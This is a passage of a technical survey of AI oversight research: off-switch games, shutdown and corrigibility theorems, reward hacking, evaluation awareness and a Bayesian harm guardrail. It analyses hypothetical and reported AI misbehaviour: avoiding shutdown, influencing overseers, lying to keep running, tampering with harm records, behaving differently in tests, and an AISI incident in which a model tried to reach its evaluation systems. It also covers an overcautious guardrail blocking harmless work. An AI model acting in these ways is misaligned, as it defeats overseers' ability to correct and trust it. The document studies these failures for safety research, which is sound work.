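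Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer if the human knows everything the agent knows, or if the agent can report everything it has seen. If the agent knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes there is no simple rule. Giving the agent less information, or letting it send the human slightly more detailed messages, can make it defer less often.

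Whether this is a safety failure depends on the constraint. If the constraint is that the human should be no worse off on average, the agent has met it, because the two share a payoff and that payoff rose. But if the constraint is that the agent never acts without permission, the agent has broken it, even though it is well-meaning and its operator is rational. Garber and colleagues also warn that the payoffs in such a model may leave out things people care about, in which case a higher payoff is not clearly a better result.

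The better plan works only if the human draws the right conclusion from being asked. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who could not agree on a plan beforehand tended to think only one or two steps into the other player's reasoning. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a failure of this kind in a warehouse. A robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the operator cannot see from the floor. The move is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator puts the chance of a fault at 30%, so she expects

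0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

and would let the robot proceed even if it asked. Asking costs 100 and would change nothing, so the robot does not ask, and most likely the stack falls into the aisle. The operator has made no error of reasoning, and the robot's goal is the same as hers.

The robot and the operator can solve this problem by agreeing on what a question means. If the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, and the operator knows this, she knows to stop the move when it asks. Tong shows that she can also come to distrust the proposal over repeated rounds, by watching how earlier moves turned out or by noticing when the robot asks.

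### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey's later paper with Everitt, *Human Control* (2023), sets aside the agent's beliefs and motives and considers how the agent and the human would have to behave. It shows that three conditions together guarantee that the human is, on average, no worse off than a neutral baseline of 0.

Obedience means that the agent and any other agents it has created shut down whenever the human asks. Vigilance means that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue would be worse on average than stopping it. Caution means that stopping the agent would leave the human at 0 or better on average.

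The proof is short. Sort the possible situations by what the human can see. Wherever continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks for shutdown and the obedient agent complies, so the human gets the shutdown outcome. Everywhere else, the human gets either the shutdown outcome or something at least as good. Hence

E[U] ≥ E[U if the agent is shut down] ≥ 0

where caution supplies the last step. To see why caution is needed, imagine an agent that has taken over a region's electricity grid. Switching it off would cost 100, and leaving it on costs 60. A vigilant human leaves it on and ends up at −60. The agent has avoided shutdown by making itself indispensable, without disobeying anyone.

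An agent could also work out when people would want it to stop, and stop without being told. Carey and Everitt prove that this gives the same guarantee if the agent is cautious. But it does not protect people who change their minds. If a vigilant human's preferences change, an obedient agent still does at least as well as shutdown, as long as the change does not undermine the human's vigilance. An agent that relies on its own reading of people may fail someone who simply wants it to obey.

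The guarantee covers only the overall balance of benefit and harm. Carey and Everitt note that an agent could satisfy all three conditions while curing cancer and manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

The premise most likely to fail is vigilance, which the theorem requires with probability one. A weaker version is easy to derive. Suppose that with probability δ the human should ask for shutdown and does not, and that continuing in those situations costs at most L more on average than stopping. The same argument then gives

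E[U] ≥ −δL

With a 1% lapse rate and a worst loss L of 10,000, the bound guarantees only that the human's average payoff is at least −100. If L has no known limit, the bound guarantees nothing.

### What vigilance demands of a real overseer

The definition is lenient in that vigilance depends on what a person can see. Tong's warehouse operator therefore counts as vigilant even while the shelf collapses, as does someone who switches off every agent immediately. Better information mainly lets a vigilant overseer stop the agent less often and get more use out of it.

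In other ways the assumption is severe. The overseer must correctly judge what the agent will do from then on, compare that with stopping it, and act on the comparison every time. The comparison depends on what is truly good for the human, which nobody knows how to write down, so it is also doubtful that anyone could measure whether the assumption holds. Carey and Everitt concede that designers who could specify what is good for the human would hardly need an off switch, since they could tell the agent to pursue it directly. They suggest aids such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, agents trained to spell out the consequences of their plans, and tools that detect lying from a model's internal workings. These may help people catch a larger share of problems, but are unlikely to help them catch every one.

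The demand is harder to meet when an agent takes many actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky and reversible an action is, supported by monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems. Developers could relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This advice is reasonable for running a business, but it does not satisfy the theorem's premise, because nobody is vigilant about the actions between checkpoints. Even if people reviewed every action, the small chance of missing something each time would add up over many actions.

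Evidence on how well people do this job is weaker than the theorems require. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which draws on computer science, psychology and law, reports that the roles in human oversight remain unclear and that researchers and practitioners struggle to design and evaluate it. Reviewers have had individual successes, such as noticing that Philipp's agent had passed off unproved statements as assumptions, but one catch is not enough to estimate an error rate.

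An organisation could measure the rate by planting errors in an agent's work and counting how many its reviewers find. The agent in the earlier example would tolerate a miss rate of at most 5%. To show a rate below that with 95% confidence, a reviewer would have to catch about 60 planted errors in a row, by the 3/n rule for clean test runs. The reviewer would also have to approve about 60 sound actions without a false alarm. The result would hold only for errors like the planted ones, and only if the reviewer is as alert in ordinary work as during the test.

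### An agent with settled goals

The off-switch result depends on the agent expecting to gain something from being overruled. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) examines an agent that expects no such gain. Clark calls an agent's goal settled if the agent believes that human intervention would neither teach it anything useful about the goal nor correct its mistakes in pursuing it. Every intervention that sets the goal back is then a pure loss. If people intervene with probability v and an intervention sets the goal back by L on average, the agent expects to lose vL. For example, a 5% chance of an intervention that would wipe out 80% of the goal is an expected loss of 4% of what the agent hopes to achieve. The agent therefore benefits from making people less likely to intervene whenever doing so sets the goal back by less than the expected loss it prevents.

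This holds for any goal that takes time and that an intervention would set back, including many harmless ones. A goal of promoting human welfare rules out getting rid of humanity, but according to Clark, it need not rule out influencing the few people who control the off switch.

The argument is sound within its limits, which Clark states carefully. It shows that the agent has an incentive to reduce oversight, but the agent will act on that incentive only if it would gain more than it loses by doing so. It is disputed whether real systems have settled goals. An agent that is certain of its goal can still value oversight if it expects people to catch its mistakes, but Clark points out that this reason weakens as the agent becomes more competent.

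The off-switch game has the same weakness. As p approaches 1, the overseer error rate that the agent can tolerate, 1 − p, approaches zero, so the incentive to defer is weakest in a confident agent with fallible overseers. More agents will fit that description as they improve, and a confident agent behaves the same way when it is wrong. Patience makes the problem worse, since Thornley's theorems in *The Shutdown Problem* show that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more to do so.

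An agent that is meant to keep deferring after it stops being uncertain needs some other reason to defer. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), that reason comes from rewards that the agent learns. Nayebi's agent gets a fixed reward for waiting, regardless of how competent its operator is.

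## The five-part utility: safety that can be scored

The fixed reward for waiting is one of five scores that Nayebi's agent adds together and tries to maximise. The design aims for corrigibility, which roughly means that an agent lets people correct it. Nayebi uses a 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues. A corrigible agent shuts down when people ask, does nothing to prevent or provoke its own shutdown, creates only sub-agents that also accept shutdown, and otherwise does its task.

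Nayebi starts from the off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, in which the agent and the operator each see only part of the situation. Nayebi's version keeps the agent's three moves (acting, waiting for permission and switching itself off) and also lets the agent send messages to the operator. Theorem 1 covers a single round with perfect scores, Theorem 2 allows for errors in the scores, and Theorem 3 covers many rounds.

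### The scores and their weights

| Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | α₁ | +1 for waiting for permission, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| Switch access | α₂ | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as it would be had the agent done nothing, and down to −1 if the agent has changed that |
| Truthfulness | α₃ | +1 if every sentence the agent sends is true, otherwise −1 |
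| Low impact | α₄ | 0 if the agent leaves a list of side goals as achievable as they would otherwise be, and down to −1 if it changes them |
| Task success | α₅ | Between −B and B, depending on how well the task goes |

The side goals might include keeping the power supply running or leaving the agent's own scores and weights unchanged. The impact score is minus the average size of the change across the list, so a change in either direction lowers the score.

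The cap on the task score is essential because, as Nayebi points out, an uncapped task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. A 100-point penalty for blocking the off switch won't deter an agent that expects to gain 101 points by blocking it. With the cap, the task can add at most 2Bα₅, the difference between the worst result and the best, so designers can choose safety weights that exceed it. Nayebi calls the resulting order lexicographic, after the way a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

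The weights must decrease from α₁ to α₅ and satisfy three conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅

Here c, which Nayebi writes as c_min, is the mildest nonzero impact score. With weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, B = 1 and c = −0.5, the left-hand sides are 10, 6 and 5 and the right-hand sides are 9.5, 3.5 and 4, so all three conditions hold.

### Theorem 1: why the best policy waits

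The theorem concludes that an agent with the highest possible average total always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact at zero. Within those limits it does the task as well as it can. Nayebi's proof takes a policy that sometimes breaks a rule and swaps each offending move for a compliant one. The total rises even if everything less important goes as badly as possible after the swap, so a policy that breaks the rule cannot be the best one. With the example weights, the comparisons are:

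| Offending move | Highest total with it | Lowest total after the swap | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without permission, or switching itself off | −10 + 6 + 1 = −3 | 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2 | 1 |
| Sending a false message | 10 − 6 + 1 = 5 | 10 + 6 − 5 − 1 = 10 | 5 |
| Causing avoidable impact | 10 + 6 − 2.5 + 1 = 14.5 | 10 + 6 − 1 = 15 | 0.5 |

In general the three margins are

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

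Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₃ = |c|α₄ − 2Bα₅

and the three weight conditions say exactly that these are positive.

The second weight, for switch access, appears in none of them. The proof assumes that an agent that waits leaves the switch working, which would be false if the agent's message led someone to unplug the switch. The proof also assumes obedience. The theorem shows that the agent waits for an answer, and the rules of the game then carry out whatever the operator decides.

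The deference result is strong in that it doesn't require a competent operator. In the original off-switch game, a confident agent waited only for a human who rarely erred, whereas Nayebi's agent waits even for someone who answers at random. But waiting may not benefit the operator. In Nayebi's example, the action is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1, so an operator who approves everything gets −2 even from a perfectly corrigible agent. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to reintroduce vigilance, the premise that the operator stops the agent whenever stopping looks better.

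The truthfulness result has a gap, because an agent can replace its false messages with true ones, and leave the true ones alone, only if it knows which are which. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a client has read a draft contract. Sending the final version today is worth 1 point, missing the deadline is worth −1, and the operator will approve only if the agent states that the client has read the draft. A false statement lowers the truthfulness score by 12 points, from +6 to −6. Making the statement therefore lowers that score by 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 points on average, but raises the task score by 2. The agent does best by making the statement, which is false one time in ten, even though all the weight conditions hold.

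With these weights, the agent can gain from making any claim whose chance of being false is below Bα₅/α₃, or one in six. A larger truthfulness weight lowers that threshold but never to zero. The result does hold if designers restrict the agent to statements that its observations can confirm or refute, such as "the mail system returned a read receipt". Deference doesn't have this problem, because an agent always knows whether it is waiting.

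The impact score, as defined, also counts the effects of actions the operator has approved, which creates a different problem. An approved action that scores −0.5 for impact lowers the agent's total by 2.5 points, more than the 2 it could gain on the task. The agent would then do better if the operator refused, and could word a truthful proposal to discourage approval. Designers would have to choose side goals that harmful work affects but useful work does not.

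### Theorem 2: how much error the scores can contain

Developers would have to learn at least some of these scores from data, and no real agent finds the best plan every time. Theorem 2 therefore allows two kinds of error. Model error, ε_model, is the largest gap between the learned total and the true total on any possible history, where a history is a complete record of one round. Planning error, ε_ctrl, is how far the agent's average true total falls short of the best achievable. Nayebi combines them as

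ε = ε_ctrl + 4ε_model

An agent that breaks a rule with probability P gives up at least P times the margin for that rule. It cannot give up more than the combined error, so P is at most ε divided by the margin. Adding the three rules gives

P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × ε

With the example weights, the sum in brackets is 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2, so keeping the failure probability within 1% requires a combined error of at most 0.01/3.2, or about 0.003. The formula relies on the truthfulness argument and so has the same gap. Its best-supported part is therefore the first term, which limits the chance of acting without permission to ε/Δ₁.

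An error of 0.003 is very small for a total that can run from −29 to 17. Even with perfect planning, the learned total must be within 0.0008 of the true one, because the formula multiplies model error by four. If all five scores can be wrong by the same amount in the same direction, each must be accurate to within about 0.00003. Multiplying every weight by a thousand doesn't help, since the errors grow by the same factor. Better proportions among the weights would loosen the requirement by less than a factor of five.

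The paper's abstract describes the scores as learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average, but Theorem 2 requires a bound on the error for every history. Suppose a lie detector is right in all but one of a million equally common cases, and in that one case it gives a lie +1 instead of −1. Its mean-squared error is only 0.000004, but its worst-case error is 2. That becomes 12 points in the weighted total, so the bound on the failure probability is 3.2 × 4 × 12, or about 154, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. An average would be good enough if the agent met cases at random, but an agent that maximises the learned total will favour the cases where the detector scores it too highly.

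### Theorem 3: why the guarantee covers only impatient agents

Over many rounds, the agent maximises a discounted sum. A point in the next round counts as γ points now, a point in the round after that counts as γ², and so on, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Changing one move can change everything that follows, so the margin in the current round must outweigh the worst possible effect on all later rounds. The theorem therefore takes as a premise that each margin is larger than

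2Mγ/(1 − γ)

where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ is a limit on the size of any round's total. (Nayebi writes it as B_max.)

No choice of weights can satisfy this premise unless γ is below 1/9. The third margin, |c|α₄ − 2Bα₅, is less than α₄, because |c| is at most 1. The first three weights are each larger than α₄, so M is more than 4α₄. The premise therefore implies

α₄ > 8α₄γ/(1 − γ)

and dividing by α₄ gives 1 − γ > 8γ, or γ < 1/9. An agent with such a discount factor would rather have one point now than eight in the next round. The example weights are more restrictive still. With a third margin of 0.5 and M = 29, γ must be below about 0.0085.

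The appendix to the July 2025 version says that values of γ up to 1/3 are feasible, because designers can raise α₄ until the third margin is large enough. But the first three weights must stay above α₄, so they must rise too, and M grows at least four times as fast as that calculation allows. For larger γ, the appendix suggests clipping the rewards to a narrower range. Clipping can't make the premise hold for a patient agent either, because if every round's reward lies between −R and R, no margin can exceed 2R. The premise requires a margin above 2Rγ/(1 − γ), so γ must still be below 1/2. The newest version, which a workshop published in February 2026, keeps the same margin condition.

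Patient agents can misbehave under this scoring, so the limit is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose the operator will switch the agent off for good unless it tells one lie. The lie loses the agent 12 points now, but a running agent earns 10 points a round for deference, and a switched-off agent presumably earns none. With γ = 0.9, all later rounds together count nine times as much as the present one, so staying on is worth about 90 points in deference alone, and the agent lies to keep earning them. Designers could give a switched-off agent the same 10 points a round. This resembles utility indifference, Stuart Armstrong's proposal to compensate an agent exactly for being shut down. In Carey's game, that proposal fails as soon as the agent has even a trivial reason to avoid the button.

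A more promising repair is to apply the safety scores only to the current round and the task score to future rounds as well. The safety weights would then have to outweigh all future task value, which is at most B/(1 − γ) before weighting, and such weights exist for any γ below 1. Theorem 3 doesn't cover this agent, because it concerns the discounted sum of all five scores. Developers would also have to train a model that plans ahead for its task but never for its safety scores, and it is unclear how they could confirm that they had done so.

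Making the agent impatient enough for Theorem 3 weakens the guarantee in another way. The bound on failure over T rounds contains the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

With the example weights and γ = 0.005, this factor is 40,201 after only three rounds, and the full bound is about 258,000 times the combined error. A 1% guarantee would need an error below 0.00000004, and the bound is zero only if there is no error at all. The bound is so large because an agent that gives the third round almost no weight loses almost nothing by misbehaving in it, so even a tiny planning error leaves room for serious misconduct.

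### No room for error in the benefit guarantee

Theorem 3 also offers a guarantee that the human does at least as well as if they had shut the agent down at the start. Here g is the lowest average task value in any round where the agent follows the rules. The theorem permits a combined error of at most

(g − B) × K₁/K₂

where K₁ and K₂ are positive numbers that depend on the other quantities. Nayebi notes that this limit is meaningful when g is at least B. But B is the highest task value possible in any round, so g cannot exceed B. If g equals B, every round that follows the rules must go perfectly and the permitted error is exactly zero. If g is below B, the limit is negative and no error can satisfy it.

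The problem comes from comparing the agent with the best possible shutdown, worth B in every round. A useful theorem, though not the published one, would instead set the value of shutdown to 0, as in the original off-switch game. The same reasoning would then require only that g be positive, and would leave some room for error.

A third part of the theorem concerns gradual loss of control. Nayebi represents it with a meter that runs from 0 (full control) to 1, and shows that if the agent follows the rules, the chance of the meter ever passing a level λ in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). For a level of 0.9 and ten rounds, this bound is 96%, which is below 1, as Nayebi says, but gives an operator very little reassurance.

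### What signal would supply each score

Even the single-round theorems need real signals for the five scores. In the July 2025 version, Nayebi proposed one for each:

| Score | Proposed signal | A case that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | The probability that the model ends its output | The model stops writing after it has already acted |
| Switch access | An estimate of the agent's influence on whether people can reach the switch | The estimate relies on a wrong guess about what would have happened without the agent |
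| Truthfulness | Fact-checking against retrieved documents | The agent says "I tested the backup", which no document confirms or denies |
| Low impact | Distances between the model's internal representations | Two situations look alike to the model but differ greatly for people |
| Task success | The ratings that developers already use in training | Raters prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one |

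Nayebi gives no worst-case error for any of these signals, but he did acknowledge that the truthfulness and impact signals worked at the length of a chat, about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), and that agents working for hours with tools would need richer data. In the newest version, he drops the list and writes that the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

Deference is the easiest part to measure. If every action has to pass through a gate that records whether the operator approved it, that record can replace the learned score and can have zero error. This relies on complete mediation, but engineers can at least inspect the gate.

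Truthfulness is much harder. Its score has only two values, so a checker that outputs one of them is either exactly right or wrong by 2. To be accurate to within 0.00003 on every history, the checker must therefore never misjudge a message. Even one rare mistake makes the bound vacuous.

The switch and impact scores both compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Nobody observes that second outcome, so evaluators need a model of the world to estimate it. An operator can test the switch in a drill, but this only shows that the switch worked that day, not that it would work after the agent's next action.

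Small effects cause a further problem for the impact score. The example assumed that the mildest impact is −0.5, which could be true if there are two yes-or-no side goals and the agent is certain about both. If an action lowers the chance of one of them by a single percentage point, the impact is only −0.005, and α₄ must be more than 400 times α₅. Nayebi suggests rounding every impact up to a multiple of some fixed step. With a step of 0.5, the original weights work again, but rounding can magnify small measurement errors. If the true impact is zero and the signal reads 0.0001, the learned score is wrong by 0.5 after rounding, which is 2.5 points in the total and again makes the bound vacuous.

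### Qualities that no score covers

Even a perfect set of signals would leave out some things people care about. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a result from economics about employees who neglect the parts of a job that nobody measures. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among several qualities, and its behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on what its designers want. They prove that the agent puts less effort than it should into qualities that the evaluation doesn't measure.

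Suppose accuracy and careful sourcing matter equally, but evaluators score only accuracy, and the evaluation accounts for three-quarters of the agent's motivation. Accuracy then has an effective weight of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, and sourcing has only 0.25. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights. Sourcing gets 1/17 of the effort, about 6%, when it should get half.

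The paper presents its axioms as undeniable, which is too strong. The model also assumes that each unit of effort improves a single quality, but careful reasoning may improve several at once. Wang and Huang accept that such overlap reduces the distortion but argue that some remains unless the overlap is perfect. For Nayebi's agent, the neglected qualities would be those missing from the list of side goals, so an action can ruin one of them and still earn a perfect impact score.

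The list would also have to grow quickly as tools are added, because each tool can go wrong alone or in combination with another. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities to check and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Evaluators who can cover five qualities per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. These counts treat all qualities alike, so they don't show that the danger grows at the same rate. A well-chosen constraint can also cover many combinations at once. For example, a spending cap applies however the agent combines its tools.

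The discussion so far has treated the evaluation as fixed. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, an agent gains more by making its work harder to evaluate than by improving it. A more capable agent could then leave its designers worse off. They acknowledge that they haven't proved such a threshold exists. If they are right, model error in Theorem 2 would depend on the agent's own behaviour, so designers could not measure it once and rely on that figure afterwards.

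There is some evidence that agents try to reach the systems that score them. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage. We can infer little about a general threshold from one incident. AISI also warns that its monitor may miss some cheating, so its counts are lower bounds.

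### What tests of behaviour can establish

Developers may not be able to estimate the errors in these scores by watching how an agent behaves in tests. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if an agent can detect any signal that it is in a test, two agents with different aims can produce exactly the same test results. For example, if every test looks artificial, no number of tests can distinguish an agent that always waits for permission from one that waits only when the task looks artificial.

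To show that a real model can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when its prompt openly signalled an evaluation. The model complied perfectly then, but its behaviour changed when the prompt signalled this less directly. Because the model was deliberately trained this way, the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not how often it does. Tests are still useful despite the theorem. They can reveal violations, and evaluators can weaken the theorem's main premise by making tests harder to distinguish from real use.

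That is difficult in practice. AISI calls models' recognition of tests a key issue in evaluating alignment. Evaluators can look for it in a model's written reasoning, but Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, found that a model can still behave differently in tests when its reasoning doesn't mention being tested. They trained models to use Python type hints, a harmless coding habit, more often in settings that resembled tests. They then resampled the reasoning until their detector found no mention of being tested. One model still had a 7.0% gap in type-hint use between test-like and ordinary settings, and a smaller model had a gap of 65.3%.

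A clean test record therefore cannot prove that the error in a score never exceeds a stated amount, as Theorem 2 requires. A mistake found in testing shows only that the worst-case error is at least that large. Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators would need information from inside the model to go further.

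## The Bayesian harm estimator: a true theory among the hypotheses

Nayebi's agent relies on one learned estimate for each of its scores, and one bad estimate can make the guarantee vacuous. A more cautious approach uses a guardrail, a program that vets each action before an agent takes it. The guardrail would keep many rival theories of how the world works and block an action if any plausible theory gave it too high a chance of causing harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that such a guardrail is unlikely ever to underestimate the danger. Their central assumption, called realizability, is that the true theory is among those the guardrail considers.

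In this setting, harm is an event that either happens or does not, and each theory gives it a probability for each action. Developers need data that carry information about harm, but they do not have to write a formula for it. The paper leaves collecting that data to later work.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Suppose nine of ten equally credible experts put the chance of harm at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 50%. The average is about 5%, so a guardrail that allows any action with an average below 10% would allow this one, even though the tenth expert may be right. Using the highest estimate avoids this mistake. But real theories are not equally credible, so the guardrail needs a rule for which ones it can ignore.

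The guardrail weighs the theories by Bayes' rule. Each theory starts with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. After each observation, the guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again.

### When the observations are independent

If the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, the true theory's weight tends to 1, and from some point on it is the heaviest. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by its harm estimate and acts on the theory with the largest product. Call that theory's weight w and its harm estimate h, and call the true theory's w\* and h\*. Once the true theory is the heaviest,

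w × h ≥ w\* × h\* ≥ w × h\*

so h is at least h\*, and the guardrail does not underestimate the harm.

The theorem guarantees that this point arrives but gives no way to tell when it has. It also assumes independent observations, which an agent rarely has because its actions affect what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and prove another bound without it.

### Why the true theory keeps some of its weight

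With dependent data, the true theory may never have the largest weight. But with probability at least 1 − d, its weight never falls below d times its starting weight, where d is any small number the designers choose.

To see why, let w be the true theory's current weight, p(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z, and q(z) the weighted average of the probabilities that all the theories give to z. By Bayes' rule the new weight is w × p(z)/q(z), so the inverse of the new weight is (1/w) × q(z)/p(z). Observation z really does occur with probability p(z), because the theory is true. The average of the new inverse weight is therefore

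Σ p(z) × (1/w) × q(z)/p(z) = (1/w) × Σ q(z) ≤ 1/w

where the sum runs over the observations that can occur. On average, then, the inverse weight never rises.

For example, suppose the true theory is that a coin is fair, a rival theory gives heads a 90% chance, and each has a weight of 1/2. The true theory's inverse weight is 2. Heads raises it to 2.8 and tails lowers it to 1.2, which average to 2.

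The inverse weight thus behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or worse. A gambler who starts with 1 euro has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 euros, since otherwise stopping at 100 would make money on average. Likewise, the inverse weight has a probability of at most d of ever reaching 1/d times its starting value, which happens exactly when the weight falls to d times its starting value. Jean Ville proved the general inequality in 1939.

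It follows that, with probability at least 1 − d, at every step and for every action, the true chance of harm is no higher than the highest estimate among theories whose current weight is at least d times the true theory's starting weight. The chance that this bound ever fails is at most d over the whole run, however long, so it does not add up from step to step as the error chances in earlier examples did.

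The inequality cannot be improved in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the true theory assigns the first observation a probability of 1%, a rival assigns it 100%, and the two assign the same probabilities to everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, a true theory with a small starting weight loses about 99% of that weight and never regains it.

### The price of caution

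Suppose the true theory starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and the designers choose d = 1%. The cutoff is then 1 in 100,000, and the guardrail must act on the worst estimate from any theory above it. (The published rule also admits some theories just below the cutoff, so it is slightly more cautious.)

A single theory that greatly overestimates risk can therefore block useful work. For example, a theory with a weight of 1 in 50,000 might give every email to a new client a 90% chance of causing a disaster. It adds less than 0.002 percentage points to the average estimate, but the guardrail has to treat the risk as 90%. One harmless email would cut the theory's weight about tenfold and take it below the cutoff, but the guardrail blocks that email, so the agent never gets the evidence. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate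 safe actions.

The designers also have to know roughly what weight the true theory started with, without knowing which theory it is. If it started at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the same cutoff gives only 90% confidence, and at 1 in 100,000 it guarantees nothing. A common way to assign starting weights is to halve a theory's weight for each extra binary digit in its description. A true theory that takes 100 binary digits to write down then starts at about 1 in 10³⁰, and a guardrail with a suitable cutoff would have to consider almost every theory anyone could state.

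Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features pay, and an arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. The guardrail starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each setting.

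With a very low cutoff, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a cutoff near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At cutoffs in between, the guardrail performed much like one that uses the average estimate, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. The theorem gives 99% confidence here only if the cutoff is below about 1 in 102,400, and it gives no guarantee once the cutoff reaches 1 in 1,024. In practice, the guardrail overestimated harm more often than the theorem guarantees. But at high cutoffs it usually underestimated the harm from actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, which are the most important ones to reject.

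Even a guardrail that knew the true list did badly when the researchers set it to allow actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. If every action carried that risk, the chance of dying within 25 turns would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. The theorem bounds the risk from each action, so operators must still set a limit low enough for the number of actions they expect.

### When the true theory is missing

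The experiment satisfied realizability by design, since the true list was always one of the 1,024. Nothing guarantees this for a guardrail in the real world. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a guardrail with only two theories, one that the coin is biased towards heads and the other that it is equally biased towards tails. The weights never settle, and each theory comes close to certainty infinitely often. If the biases are 70%, getting 55 heads in 100 tosses favours the heads theory by about 4,800 to 1, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) notes of a similar case that someone who trusts the model can become strongly convinced that one theory is better when both are equally bad.

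If one theory is closer to the truth than the others, its weight usually tends to 1. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an observation and the probability the theory gives it. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states this result for a list of separate theories, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a version for much larger families. But *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* gives a case in which the weights never settle on the closest theory, even though that theory starts with substantial weight.

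The closest theory may also be wrong about harm. According to *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013), the estimate of any quantity approaches the value given by the best-fitting theory. Suppose theory A predicts every gauge reading in a factory perfectly but treats one valve as harmless. Theory B predicts the readings slightly less well but correctly gives a 50% chance that opening the valve causes an explosion. If the two theories start out equally probable and each reading favours A by a factor of 1.01, B's probability falls below 1 in 100,000 after about 1,160 readings. From then on the guardrail allows the agent to open the valve, and further readings only lower the estimated risk.

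A small change to the proof shows that a nearly true theory can replace the true one under stricter conditions. Suppose the nearly true theory gives every possible history at least c times its true probability, and its estimate of harm is never more than ε too low. Then, with probability at least 1 − d, its weight stays above c × d times its starting weight, so a guardrail with that lower cutoff underestimates the true chance of harm by at most ε.

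But c covers the whole history, so small errors compound. If the theory gives each observation 1% too little probability, c falls to about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 observations. The cutoff in the earlier example would have to drop from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2.3 billion, which would admit many additional alarmist theories. A nearly true theory is still useful over short runs, or if its errors become rare.

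Realizability can also fail partway through, if the record of harm stops being accurate. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in that one predicts actual harm and the other predicts recorded harm. No evidence can separate them while the records are accurate. But suppose an agent tampers with the records so that a harmful event is recorded as harmless. If the theory of actual harm gave that event a 99% chance of harm, the false record cuts that theory's weight about a hundredfold. A low enough cutoff keeps both theories under consideration until the tampering, and if tampering itself counts as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Once the records have been tampered with, there is no such assurance, because the evidence is corrupt.

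### An estimator with no stake in the answer

These theorems also assume that the guardrail can compute the weights exactly, which is impossible for a realistic model of the world. Developers would have to train a neural network to approximate the weights, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. Worse, the network might have aims of its own and understate the harm from actions that serve them.

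*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a suitable training method makes this unlikely. The paper describes part of Scientist AI, a project of LawZero, the organisation Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the system was still under construction in November 2026, so there are no measurements of a finished version.

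Its core, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Developers first attach each claim in the training data to its source. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that the Sun does not revolve around the Earth, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. The Predictor can then treat human writing as evidence to explain, whereas an ordinary language model learns to imitate it and may pick up the writers' goals.

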